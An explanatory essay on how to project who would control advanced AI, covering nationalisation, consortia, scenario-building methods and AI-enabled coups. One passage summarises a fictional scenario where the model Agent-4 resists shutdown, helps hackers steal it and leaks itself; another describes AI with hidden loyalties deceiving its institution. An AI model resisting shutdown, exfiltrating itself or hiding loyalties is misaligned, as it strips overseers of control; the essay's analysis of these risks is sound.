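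Governments may not take control, mainly because they may be too late. Segal points out that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could surprise officials. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on AI research outside defence was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Nationalisation would also raise disputes over compensation, intellectual property and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. Adam Thierer, who opposes government control, observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for it. If so, such calls are weak evidence that a takeover is coming.

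Whether a government or a company would control AGI depends mostly on how quickly it is developed. If AGI arrives over several years, it is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government leaving a company in sole charge of it. If the decisive progress takes a few weeks inside one company, officials may not understand what has happened until that company is difficult to stop. A projection of a fast transition should therefore include a scenario in which the state never takes over.

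Whether government control would be good is a separate question. The essay's main argument for government control is that fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances for an accident or a malicious user. The main concerns it raises are that government control could concentrate power in dangerous hands and turn a race between companies into a race between hostile states.

### Companies, national projects and consortia

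The main proposals for organising an AGI project would give these powers to different people. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government, presumably the United States, could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise a company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares. Bostrom thinks established property law would be more reliable than institutions invented for AGI, and that rival powers with a stake in a company would have less reason to sabotage it.

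A government might break such a promise once AGI became valuable enough. To make this harder, the company could put data centres in several countries or give foreign governments a remote off switch. In one version, several countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres keep running only while enough of them send signed messages. With nine countries and at least four messages required, any six could shut down the data centres by withholding theirs. The foreign governments could stop the system but not redirect or copy it. The host government would still have the buildings, and with enough time it might find a way to remove the switch.

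Bostrom also argues that this arrangement would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

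This calculation is better evidence about who would profit than about who would be in control, because a company could share its profits with the whole world while a few people made all the decisions. In Bostrom's example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and the founders might receive the 1,000-vote shares. If they owned one share in every thousand and everyone else had one-vote shares, the founders would have just over half the votes. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely distributed.

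Forethought prefers a government-led project because corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. Even if a company's AGI formally answered to the board, the chief executive might outwit or ignore it. Bostrom is less confident that governments would do better. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, then vice president, did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt died. A national project would also give rival states a stronger incentive to build their own.

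An international consortium would spread authority more widely. Forethought's coalition of democracies would be temporary, with each country's share of the votes fixed in advance. If votes depended on population, a country might use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens and outvote the others. Bostrom compares two models: CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite consortium in which a country's votes depended largely on how much it invested in the system and used it. He worries that a consortium would be slow to set up and, because its staff would come from many countries, easy to spy on.

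An AGI consortium would not necessarily be the only holder of the technology. Intelsat, for example, faced a rival built by the Soviet Union and other socialist countries. If the consortium's members kept their own national projects, the analyst might have to count them as independent holders. Countries outside the consortium could also demand the model's weights by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Forethought thinks such threats would be less effective against a consortium that included the whole chip supply chain.

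### Who decides inside the controller

Even a correct answer such as "the United States" leaves open which Americans decide. In late May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign the order on voluntary reviews, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning to object. A faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed. Trump signed a slightly different version on 2 June. Ten days later, and about three weeks after the cancelled ceremony, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, forcing a product off the market.

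A projection that treats the United States as one actor with stable aims would have missed this reversal. It would also miss the possibility that the people in charge use the technology against other Americans. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats. The United States would still control the technology in both cases, but power inside the country would be distributed very differently.

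Stead and Hobbs point out that company leaders need boards and senior executives, just as heads of state have always needed generals and officials to carry out their orders. AI systems that obey the leader directly could make those people unnecessary, which would weaken an important check and might make a coup easier. To find out who is in charge, the analyst can ask who could countermand an order and who could dismiss the person who gave it. If nobody could do either, the case counts as control by one leader, whatever the organisation's charter provides.

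Who controls the technology matters more when events move quickly. Bostrom compares a fast transition to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgment because nobody can write regulations fast enough. The result then depends heavily on who happens to hold a few key positions.

### How control changes hands

A thief who copies a model's weights can use the technology and, with enough skill and computing power, redirect it. The owner can then no longer deny the technology to others. But the owner still has the weights, and the theft doesn't give the thief any power to stop the owner from using them. Publishing the weights puts everyone who downloads them in the same position as the thief. Neither theft nor publication is easy to reverse.

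A merger, by contrast, turns several holders into one. In Bostrom's single-company version, the government might waive antitrust law to help the leading company buy its competitors. That would lengthen the company's lead without any new invention, because its nearest remaining rival would be one that had been further behind.

Governments can acquire companies that are failing as well as companies that are powerful. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially, which could happen because new models lose their value within months. Buying a failing company would give the government its models and computers, but not necessarily the researchers who know how to improve them. A minority stake would give the government even less, since a shareholder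 without enough votes may be unable to stop or redirect anything the company does. The Trump administration has already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel and has shown interest in stakes in AI companies.

An election can change who gives the orders while the owners, computers and staff stay the same. A ten-year projection for the United States that begins in December 2026 includes three presidential elections. The analyst should either project what different winners would do with the technology or explain why the first president to control it could prevent a successor from taking over.

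## Building a consistent set of scenarios

To turn a list of possible controllers into scenarios, the analyst also has to decide how long the lead lasts, how fast the technology spreads, and which other factors might matter. Some of these choices are incompatible. Analysts usually combine several variables and discard the contradictory combinations, cross two variables to make a grid, or change one or two assumptions in an existing scenario.

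### From 12 combinations to eight

Morphological analysis means listing the possible values of several variables, forming every combination, and removing those that contradict themselves. If the controller can be a company, a government or many independent holders, the lead can be long or short, and diffusion can be fast or slow, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations to check.

Many holders cannot go with a long lead, because a holder far ahead of the rest would count as a single controller. This removes two combinations, one with fast diffusion and one with slow. A company or government also cannot keep a long lead if rivals quickly get the same technology, which removes two more and leaves eight:

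| Controller | Long lead, slow diffusion | Long lead, fast diffusion | Short lead, slow diffusion | Short lead, fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Keep | Strike out | Keep | Keep |
| Government | Keep | Strike out | Keep | Keep |
| Many holders | Strike out | Strike out | Keep | Keep |

Whether to rule out scenarios that combine a long lead with fast diffusion depends on what is spreading. A company could sell last year's model all over the world and still be a year ahead with this year's. The combination is contradictory if "diffusion" means the spread of the controller's best version, but possible if it means the spread of any useful version. Under the second definition, the analyst should restore both excluded cases.

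Three pairs of the eight scenarios have the same lead and diffusion but differ in whether the holder is a company or a government. Scenarios with many holders are harder to compare with the others because they all have a short lead. Comparing one of them with a scenario in which a company has a long lead changes both the holder and the lead.

### Checking pairs

It is easy to read through 12 combinations, but the number grows quickly. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives the example of seven variables with six values each, which have 279,936 combinations. Analysts therefore check pairs of values. If two values cannot occur together, they can strike out every combination that contains both:

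number of combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

number of pairs to check = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two variables

Here v is the number of values a variable can take. Seven variables form 21 pairs, each with 36 pairs of values, so 756 judgments are enough. The small example has 16 pairs of values but only 12 combinations, so checking pairs would save no work there.

An analyst could avoid all this by studying one variable at a time. Hua and Belfield did this in a study of European competition law when their variables produced 486 combinations, according to Convergence Analysis. But considering variables together can reverse a conclusion drawn from one alone. For example, AGI in five years may seem worse than AGI in 20, but someone who learned that AGI would be easy to make safe might prefer it sooner.

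Analysts strike out pairs for different reasons. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) gives examples from his own projects. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, giving everyone the same quality of shelter logically contradicted building shelters only in the largest cities. In a Japanese study of disasters, participants ruled out preventing earthquakes because nobody knows how to do it. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving specialised equipment to crews without proper training, which was possible but bad policy. Ritchey wants analysts to label this last kind of judgment clearly, because readers may otherwise think an option is impossible when the analyst only objected to it.

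An analyst can also easily rule out too many combinations, such as many holders with slow diffusion. Many holders usually go with fast diffusion, but several states could each invent the technology in secret and share it with nobody. Ritchey warns that beginners often find contradictions between variables that are only indirectly connected. He also notes that sets of long-term scenarios often stay large, because it is hard to be confident that something will not happen in the distant future.

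### The UK government's scenarios

British officials have used this method to prepare for different AI futures. For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts in 2023 and listed 27 sources of uncertainty. It grouped these into five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Each had two extreme outcomes, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

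The office then tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which reduced the number from 32 to 13. Experts voted on these, and the office chose five that seemed sufficiently diverse and interesting. Only the first cut was about consistency, so the eight futures dropped in the second were still possible.

Finally, the office wrote a story for each scenario and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty:

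| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Safety scores 1 or 2 wherever access is open, and 4 or 5 wherever it is restricted. This pattern is not evidence that open access makes AI dangerous, because the set includes no safe future with open access and no unsafe one with restricted access. Cooperation never scores above 3. The scenarios are gloomy partly by design. The office assumed no new action by the UK government, so that officials could test policies against the scenarios, and it excluded largely favourable futures.

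The Government Office for Science revised the set in June 2026. The new report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, uses the same method but treats job losses separately from AI adoption, since people could use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. This makes six uncertainties, which have 64 combinations if only the two extremes of each are counted, or 5⁶ = 15,625 if all five points on each scale are. The office again published five scenarios, including a more hopeful one called Augmented Growth.

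Only one of the new scenarios, Take-Off, involves a sudden leap in AI. In it, the United States controls access to the best systems, China is close behind, and the systems have hidden goals. An analyst could use Take-Off as one case in a larger study. But the set has no second scenario in which someone else controls access after a sudden leap, so an analyst can't use it alone to judge how much it matters who does.

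### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 variables and kept nine. It set aside those that worked mainly through other variables, such as a public backlash against AI, and those that mainly resulted from them, such as job losses. Each of the remaining nine had a yes-or-no answer:

- Can AI agents reliably do economically useful work?
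- Can AI speed up AI research at least threefold?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to make very capable AI share its developer's goals (the alignment problem)?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of everyone else?
- Are powerful open-weight models available?
- Are the American and Chinese governments racing each other with large national projects?
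- Is there a binding international agreement that restricts the most dangerous AI?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. Two of the variables the Centre set aside are important for projecting who holds power. One was a sudden take-off, which it thought would matter mainly by making misaligned AI more likely. The other was an AI-based decisive strategic advantage, which it treated as a likely result of superintelligence. That may be right, but it assumes that capability converts into power.

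The Centre then looked for combinations of two or three answers to exclude. It ruled out a government race without automated AI research, because it thought AI would not become a top security priority until research sped up. This is an empirical judgment, and a government could start racing because it expected research to speed up. The Centre also excluded combinations with unsolved alignment but no automated research, and those with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse.

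The Centre excluded the triplet of a developer a year ahead of everyone, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. This is a contradiction if the front-runner is American, since it would be at least a year ahead of China too. But a Chinese developer could be a year ahead of everyone without contradiction, because the best American developer would then certainly be less than a year ahead of China. By excluding the triplet, the Centre may have unintentionally ruled out a Chinese front-runner.

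Applied literally, these four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The Centre used its judgment to reduce these to about ten types, grouping combinations that seemed to describe the same story. It expected about ten to cover the range without overwhelming readers. It then drafted the scenarios year by year and asked 20 experts for criticism. For example, the drafts had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. After some feedback that it might instead lead to a long, wary standoff, the Centre wrote both endings. The version published in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) has five main scenarios.

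### Crossing two axes

A grid of two variables is much easier to take in. Two years after sketching the four worlds described earlier, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, crossed the centralisation of AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes:

| | United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI development stops |
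|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

This grid is flawed because its columns are outcomes, so each scenario already specifies who gains power. A conditional projection should work that out instead. Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a crucial determinant of the outcome, but every outcome appears once in each row, so the grid would look the same if centralisation made no difference.

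The grid is more useful for working backwards from an outcome to the conditions it requires. For the coalition of democracies to come out ahead, Pavel and colleagues assume that the United States keeps its lead in research and talent, that American organisations adopt AGI quickly, and that military defence keeps up with offence. These assumptions explain the result more than centralisation does. A grid that crossed centralisation with whether AGI favours attackers or defenders would leave the distribution of power open, as a projection should.

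Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their axes are "not fully independent". For example, a government that restricts the sale of advanced chips can make AGI development more centralised. They also considered an outcome where the United States and its adversaries both gain power at everyone else's expense, but included it in the first two columns because one side would usually gain more. That outcome might be the most important one for a country such as Brazil or Indonesia.

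### Changing an existing story

The AI Futures Project wrote a new scenario by changing two main assumptions in *AI 2027*. The leading company now has close rivals, and its most capable model, Agent-4, resists when the company tries to shut it down. In the original slowdown ending, the company shuts the model down without resistance. The lead author kept the dates the same so that readers could more easily see the effects of the changes.

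In the resulting scenario, Agent-4 secretly helps Chinese hackers steal it, allies itself with China's leading model and later leaks itself onto the internet, where more than a dozen governments adopt it. The United States shuts down its own copies but can use a rival company's better-aligned model instead. After an attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the AI systems divide up outer space. Agent-4 and the Chinese model get three quarters, and the United States and its allies get the rest.

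A story like this can show connections that a grid would not. For example, close rivals usually look dangerous because they discourage each company from slowing down, but in this scenario they also give the government an alternative when the leading model turns out to be hostile.

It is harder to tell which change caused which difference between the stories. The author also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important. The rival's model turns out well partly because the author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Even without these smaller changes, separating the effects of the two main ones takes four stories: one with neither change, one with only the close rivals, one with only the resistance, and one with both. The project has written the first and the last. Separating all five changes would take 32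 stories (2⁵).

The author was surprised by how closely the new ending resembled the original slowdown ending. This might mean that different struggles for control tend to end in the same kind of bargain. But the author had borrowed a central idea from *AI 2027*, an AI system that enforces a treaty, and acknowledged that the resemblance might reflect a lack of imagination. The treaty holds in the story largely because the alternative, a world war, was harder to model. Kokotajlo found the outcome a bit too optimistic and thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, which would have produced a very different distribution of power from the same starting point.

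### Faults to look for

A yes-or-no variable can hide large differences of degree. The Centre for Future Generations counts a developer as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an 11-month lead gives a capability ratio of about 8 and a one-month lead gives a ratio of 1.2, but neither makes the developer a clear front-runner. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, has a similar problem. It divides competition into four phases, depending on whether the United States and China are still pursuing AGI, are close to it or have it. CNAS admits that these phases might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a clear moment that others can observe.

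The Government Office for Science called its own pairs of extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification" and added the five-point scores at the end. It had already chosen its five combinations, so the scores could refine those but could not add an intermediate case. The line between two extremes is better placed where the outcome could change. For a projection of power, a lead could count as long if it lasts longer than the controller needs to convert its capability into power.

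A set of scenarios looks more varied than it is when its variables affect one another. The Centre tried to choose independent variables, but it also observed that powerful open-weight models limit how far ahead any one actor can get, so those two variables overlap. In the 2026 British scenarios, more capable AI generally leads to more adoption, and none of the five combines high capability with low adoption. The office acknowledges that this combination is possible, and it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. To find overlaps, the analyst can check whether changing one variable in each pair would usually change the other. If it would, the analyst should either drop one or write at least one scenario in which one changes without the other.

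Analysts also drop cases that are possible but seem uninteresting. The Centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought futures with misuse were more relevant to policy and it wanted fewer scenarios, not because it considered these futures unlikely. This choice is sensible for planning how to prevent misuse, but for studying power it removes one of the most important cases, in which the technology spreads widely, no disaster follows, and nobody comes to dominate. The Centre also excluded futures in which alignment is unsolved and research is not automated. This is odder still, since that was roughly the state of the world when it finished its work in April 2025. It reasoned that alignment matters less if AI remains weak, but that is a reason to treat solved and unsolved alignment as one case, not to remove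 either.

The simplest safeguard is to publish a list of every excluded combination with the reason for excluding it. Ritchey recommends recording the reasons during the exercise, because people soon forget them. Ritchey also recommends flagging combinations that are possible but too expensive or too risky. A reader with a different question can then restore any excluded combination.

### Why a set of scenarios is not a probability distribution

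Counts of scenarios should not be treated as probabilities, because they depend on how the analyst divides the categories. In the small example, a company is in control in three of the eight scenarios, a government in three, and many holders in two. If the analyst splits "government" into a government under its normal checks and a president whom nobody can overrule, there are 11 scenarios, and the state is in control in six of them. Its share rises from 38 to 55 percent, although nothing about the world has changed.

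Scenarios that are assigned probabilities also have to cover every possible future exactly once. The British scenarios overlap, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each. The sets also have gaps, and the missing futures are not a random sample. Even if large-scale misuse would occur in only half of all futures with powerful open-weight models, it occurs in every such future in the Centre's set. Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for their impact and included some they thought unlikely. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work, and the Centre considered assigning them but decided against it.

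Using more variables and a computer does not solve this problem. According to Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues defined 14 variables with 15,116,544 possible combinations, surveyed experts about each variable, and used morphological analysis to find the four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. These clusters show which developments the experts expected to occur together, so they are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts. An analyst who wants probabilities has to estimate them separately and reserve some probability for futures the set leaves out.

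## Projecting political power

Governments need people to fight, police, administer and persuade on their behalf. A new technology gives its controller political power if it can do some of this work better than those people, or do it without their consent. To trace how the technology leads to political power, an analyst can ask what it can do, which of these tasks that covers, whose cooperation it replaces, and who can still refuse to cooperate.

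The number of people replaced is by itself a poor guide to who holds power. If a ruler replaces 99 of every 100 soldiers with machines, but the machines still need human mechanics, the mechanics can stop the army.

### Why rulers need supporters

Selectorate theory explains a government's policies by how many people its leader has to please. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues distinguish between the selectorate (everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader) and the winning coalition (the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power). In a dictatorship the winning coalition may be a few dozen generals and officials, while in a democracy it may be half the voters.

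A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as money, which only they receive, or with public goods, such as a free press, which everyone enjoys. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, calculate what the leader then has left to spend freely:

leader's surplus = free revenue + taxes − cost of public goods − (W × private reward per supporter)

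Giving each member of the winning coalition 10 units takes 500 units if there are 50 members and 500,000 if there are 50,000, so leaders with large coalitions rely more on public goods. Small coalitions also tend to be more loyal. If a challenger takes over, each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. With a selectorate of 10,000, that chance is 0.5 percent for a coalition of 50 and 50 percent for a coalition of 5,000, so members of the smaller coalition have more reason to stay with the present leader.

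People outside the coalition can revolt, and some public goods help them do so. Free speech and freedom of assembly make people more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also make it easier to organise. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, a leader who needs fewer than 39 supporters is safe from revolt because the public cannot organise, and one who needs more than 662 is safe because the public is fairly content. Leaders in between have to prevent a revolt. They do best by restricting these freedoms if they need up to 494 supporters, and by expanding them if they need more.

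Free revenue is income that requires little work from citizens, such as oil money or foreign aid. A leader who has it loses less when the population becomes poorer, which makes repression more attractive. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical tests, governments facing a threat of revolution tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian if they had free revenue, and to democratise if they did not.

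Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why rich elites gave poorer people the vote when this was likely to raise taxes. In their model, the poor can revolt only in some years, when conditions favour it. The elite could then buy peace by sharing its wealth, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of continued sharing credible, because they can then set taxes themselves. A rare threat of revolt is therefore more likely to bring democracy than a frequent one. If the threat keeps returning, the elite has to keep sharing its wealth, so the poor can believe its promises without having the vote.

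Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, emphasises what elites lose by using repression. Elites may have to create democracy when those losses are large enough and nobody believes their promises.

The threat of revolt is probably only part of the explanation. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women. Aidt and Franck (2025) report in *Democratization and the threat of revolution* that evidence from stock market reactions is mixed, though many other studies support the theory. If AI left citizens unable to revolt, a democracy that rests on shared values or party competition could still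 survive.

### What AI could replace

AI could weaken the public's position by giving the government revenue that does not depend on human work, by reducing the number of supporters a leader needs, or by making revolts less likely to succeed. If a government got 80 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a crackdown that halved what people produce would cost it 40 percent of its revenue. If AI companies later provided 80 percent of the revenue and people's work only 20 percent, the same crackdown would cost it 10 percent.

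How far AI could reduce the need for supporters depends on the task:

| Task | What AI would have to do | Whose cooperation it could replace | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Operate weapons without human crews | Soldiers and officers | Mechanics, arms makers, suppliers of fuel and parts |
| Policing | Watch the population and make arrests | Police officers, informers, analysts | Judges, prison staff, technicians |
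| Administering | Assess taxes, pay benefits, draft rules | Civil servants | Legislators, courts, local governments |
| Persuading | Write messages and choose who sees them | Party workers, friendly journalists | The audience, independent media |

Administering and persuading mostly require software, so AI could take over much of this work soon after it became capable enough. For AI to fight and make arrests, somebody would also have to build drones or robots. A ruler might therefore be able to persuade people without human help long before being able to coerce them without it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI systems enable authoritarianism, notes that authoritarian rulers already manipulate information as a cheap alternative to repression.

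*Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all economic and military work, because people would have no labour to withhold and no effective means of fighting. This conclusion holds only if the last column of the table is nearly empty. If a few hundred technicians could still shut everything down, the ruler would have to keep them happy.

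Even partial automation could hurt everyone else if it let a ruler depend on fewer supporters. According to selectorate theory, a ruler whose winning coalition shrinks from 50,000 people to 500 can afford to pay its members privately and has less reason to provide schools or a free press. The remaining supporters might live very well and would have little reason to object.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

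The leader of an institution could use AI that is loyal to them to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse illegal orders. This could begin without a plot if, for example, an army rushed during a crisis to buy robots whose developers had trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. After a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace even the people who had helped.

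AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. They would appear to serve an institution while secretly serving someone else, most likely a senior executive at the company that made them. If AI systems did most of the work of developing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems used by the government or the army. Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but that deception is basic and easy to discover. Detection methods should also improve, but outside auditors might have much weaker AI than the company they were checking.

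The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough computing power to run between 1 million and 10 billion systems, each as productive as a human expert. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so these systems would be equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion human workers. About 20 million people worldwide work in research and development, so the company's AI workforce would be between a quarter and 2,500 times that size.

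The estimate is this uncertain mainly because nobody knows how much computation a human brain performs. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible because AI software will probably become more efficient. Even so, plotters with a large research workforce would have to get weapons built or take over weapons the state already had.

Coup plotters may need only a few battalions, which have sometimes been enough when they persuaded other forces not to intervene. But 80,000 Hours points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that a group that seized one government would still be far from making all the important decisions in the world.

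Loyal AI and hidden loyalties become dangerous only once governments and armies rely on AI for important work, so governments have a chance to act first. They could buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to obey the law, and make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues believe such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early, but they acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power.

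A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would worry less about mutiny but would face a new danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that someone who hacked into an automated army could take command of it as well as disable it.

### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall.

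Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make states less dependent on their citizens. AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace police and soldiers. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow without AI. Each change might look like an improvement, with less crime, less corruption and better public services. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

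Davidson and colleagues describe people who break rules to gain power, so auditors and investigators could in principle catch them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, officials might obey every rule, and there might be no moment at which anyone took control. Preventing coups would not solve this problem. An analyst who always asks which person or organisation ends up in charge could overlook it, because there might be no human in charge.

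The main evidence from existing politics is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to its citizens. But this evidence may not apply to established democracies. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, free revenue leads to repression where the winning coalition is small, but where it is large, the leader has to spend much of the money on public goods. A democracy that received most of its revenue from AI companies might become a generous welfare state, provided that leaders still needed millions of votes.

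Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the votes would keep their influence. A government that no longer depended on its citizens would lose little by ignoring them, and better surveillance could let it stop protests before they grew. Acemoglu and Robinson's model cannot settle this disagreement because they assume an elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it. They argue that an elite has much to lose from excluding people once political parties exist. That may have been true mainly because the people excluded could strike, riot or refuse to fight.

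*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who saw their influence shrinking might restrict AI while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries and companies that held back would fall behind competitors. This reply is stronger for weapons, where falling behind could be fatal, than for courts or welfare offices, where a country could keep human staff and just pay more for them.

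### Why dominance might not follow

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, argues that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The country would have to use AGI for specific valuable tasks, at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives, and sometimes this would not work. Stokes considers five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the two countries, and limits on each: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and wider political effects.

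The political scientist James Fearon details several of the reasons for doubt in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even if growth made a country's economy vastly larger, it would not be safe for that country to invade a nuclear-armed rival. He also thinks AI propaganda would probably leave people more divided and distrustful than obedient. A government could use such propaganda to weaken its opponents, but it would also find a distrustful public harder to lead.

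New military capabilities take time to build. Even if AGI found a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, people would still have to set up factories, train units and settle thousands of details, often while disagreeing about what they wanted. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains would go to whichever country used AGI to reform its arms industry, and that such reform would depend more on the country's politics than on its AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* likewise predicts that political and military realities will limit the benefits of smarter and faster decisions.

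The other two mechanisms could easily make the leading country weaker. A government that lost control of its AI would lose power along with everyone else, and fear of losing control might discourage the leading government from using AI in its army at all. Wider political effects could include unemployment and unrest, which would distract the government. They could also help a leader gain power at home even as the country weakened abroad, since Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems loyal to a leader to get less scrutiny during an emergency.

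Rival institutions are another obstacle. 80,000 Hours expects people who have power today, including voters, journalists and civil society groups, to defend it if they can tell what is happening. AI could help them by combining millions of people's preferences to make democracy more direct, making governments more transparent, and giving ordinary users advice that once required a team of experts. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's terms, such tools would make it easier for citizens to organise.

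These benefits depend on who has access to the best systems. If citizens and courts have AI roughly as capable as the government's, they can check official claims and coordinate against abuses. If they have only weaker AI, the government may be able to predict what they will do, and a biased AI adviser could persuade them that nothing is wrong.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

The strongest limit on dominance abroad is a nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate after an attack. In an 80,000 Hours interview conducted by Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani calls this second-strike capability the central pillar of deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy adds that as long as deterrence holds, even a country with much better AI will face large limits on what it can impose on nuclear-armed adversaries.

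Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear forces. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on strength. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. Unlike the United States during its nuclear monopoly, the first country with AGI would face rivals that could already destroy its cities.

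To escape this situation, the country would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. This is difficult because so many things have to go right at once. If an attacker had to destroy 100 targets and had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance for each, it would be about 90 percent, leaving a one in ten chance of retaliation. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole operation, so it would have little basis for trusting these figures. Fearon therefore doubts that AGI could give any leader high confidence in such an attack.

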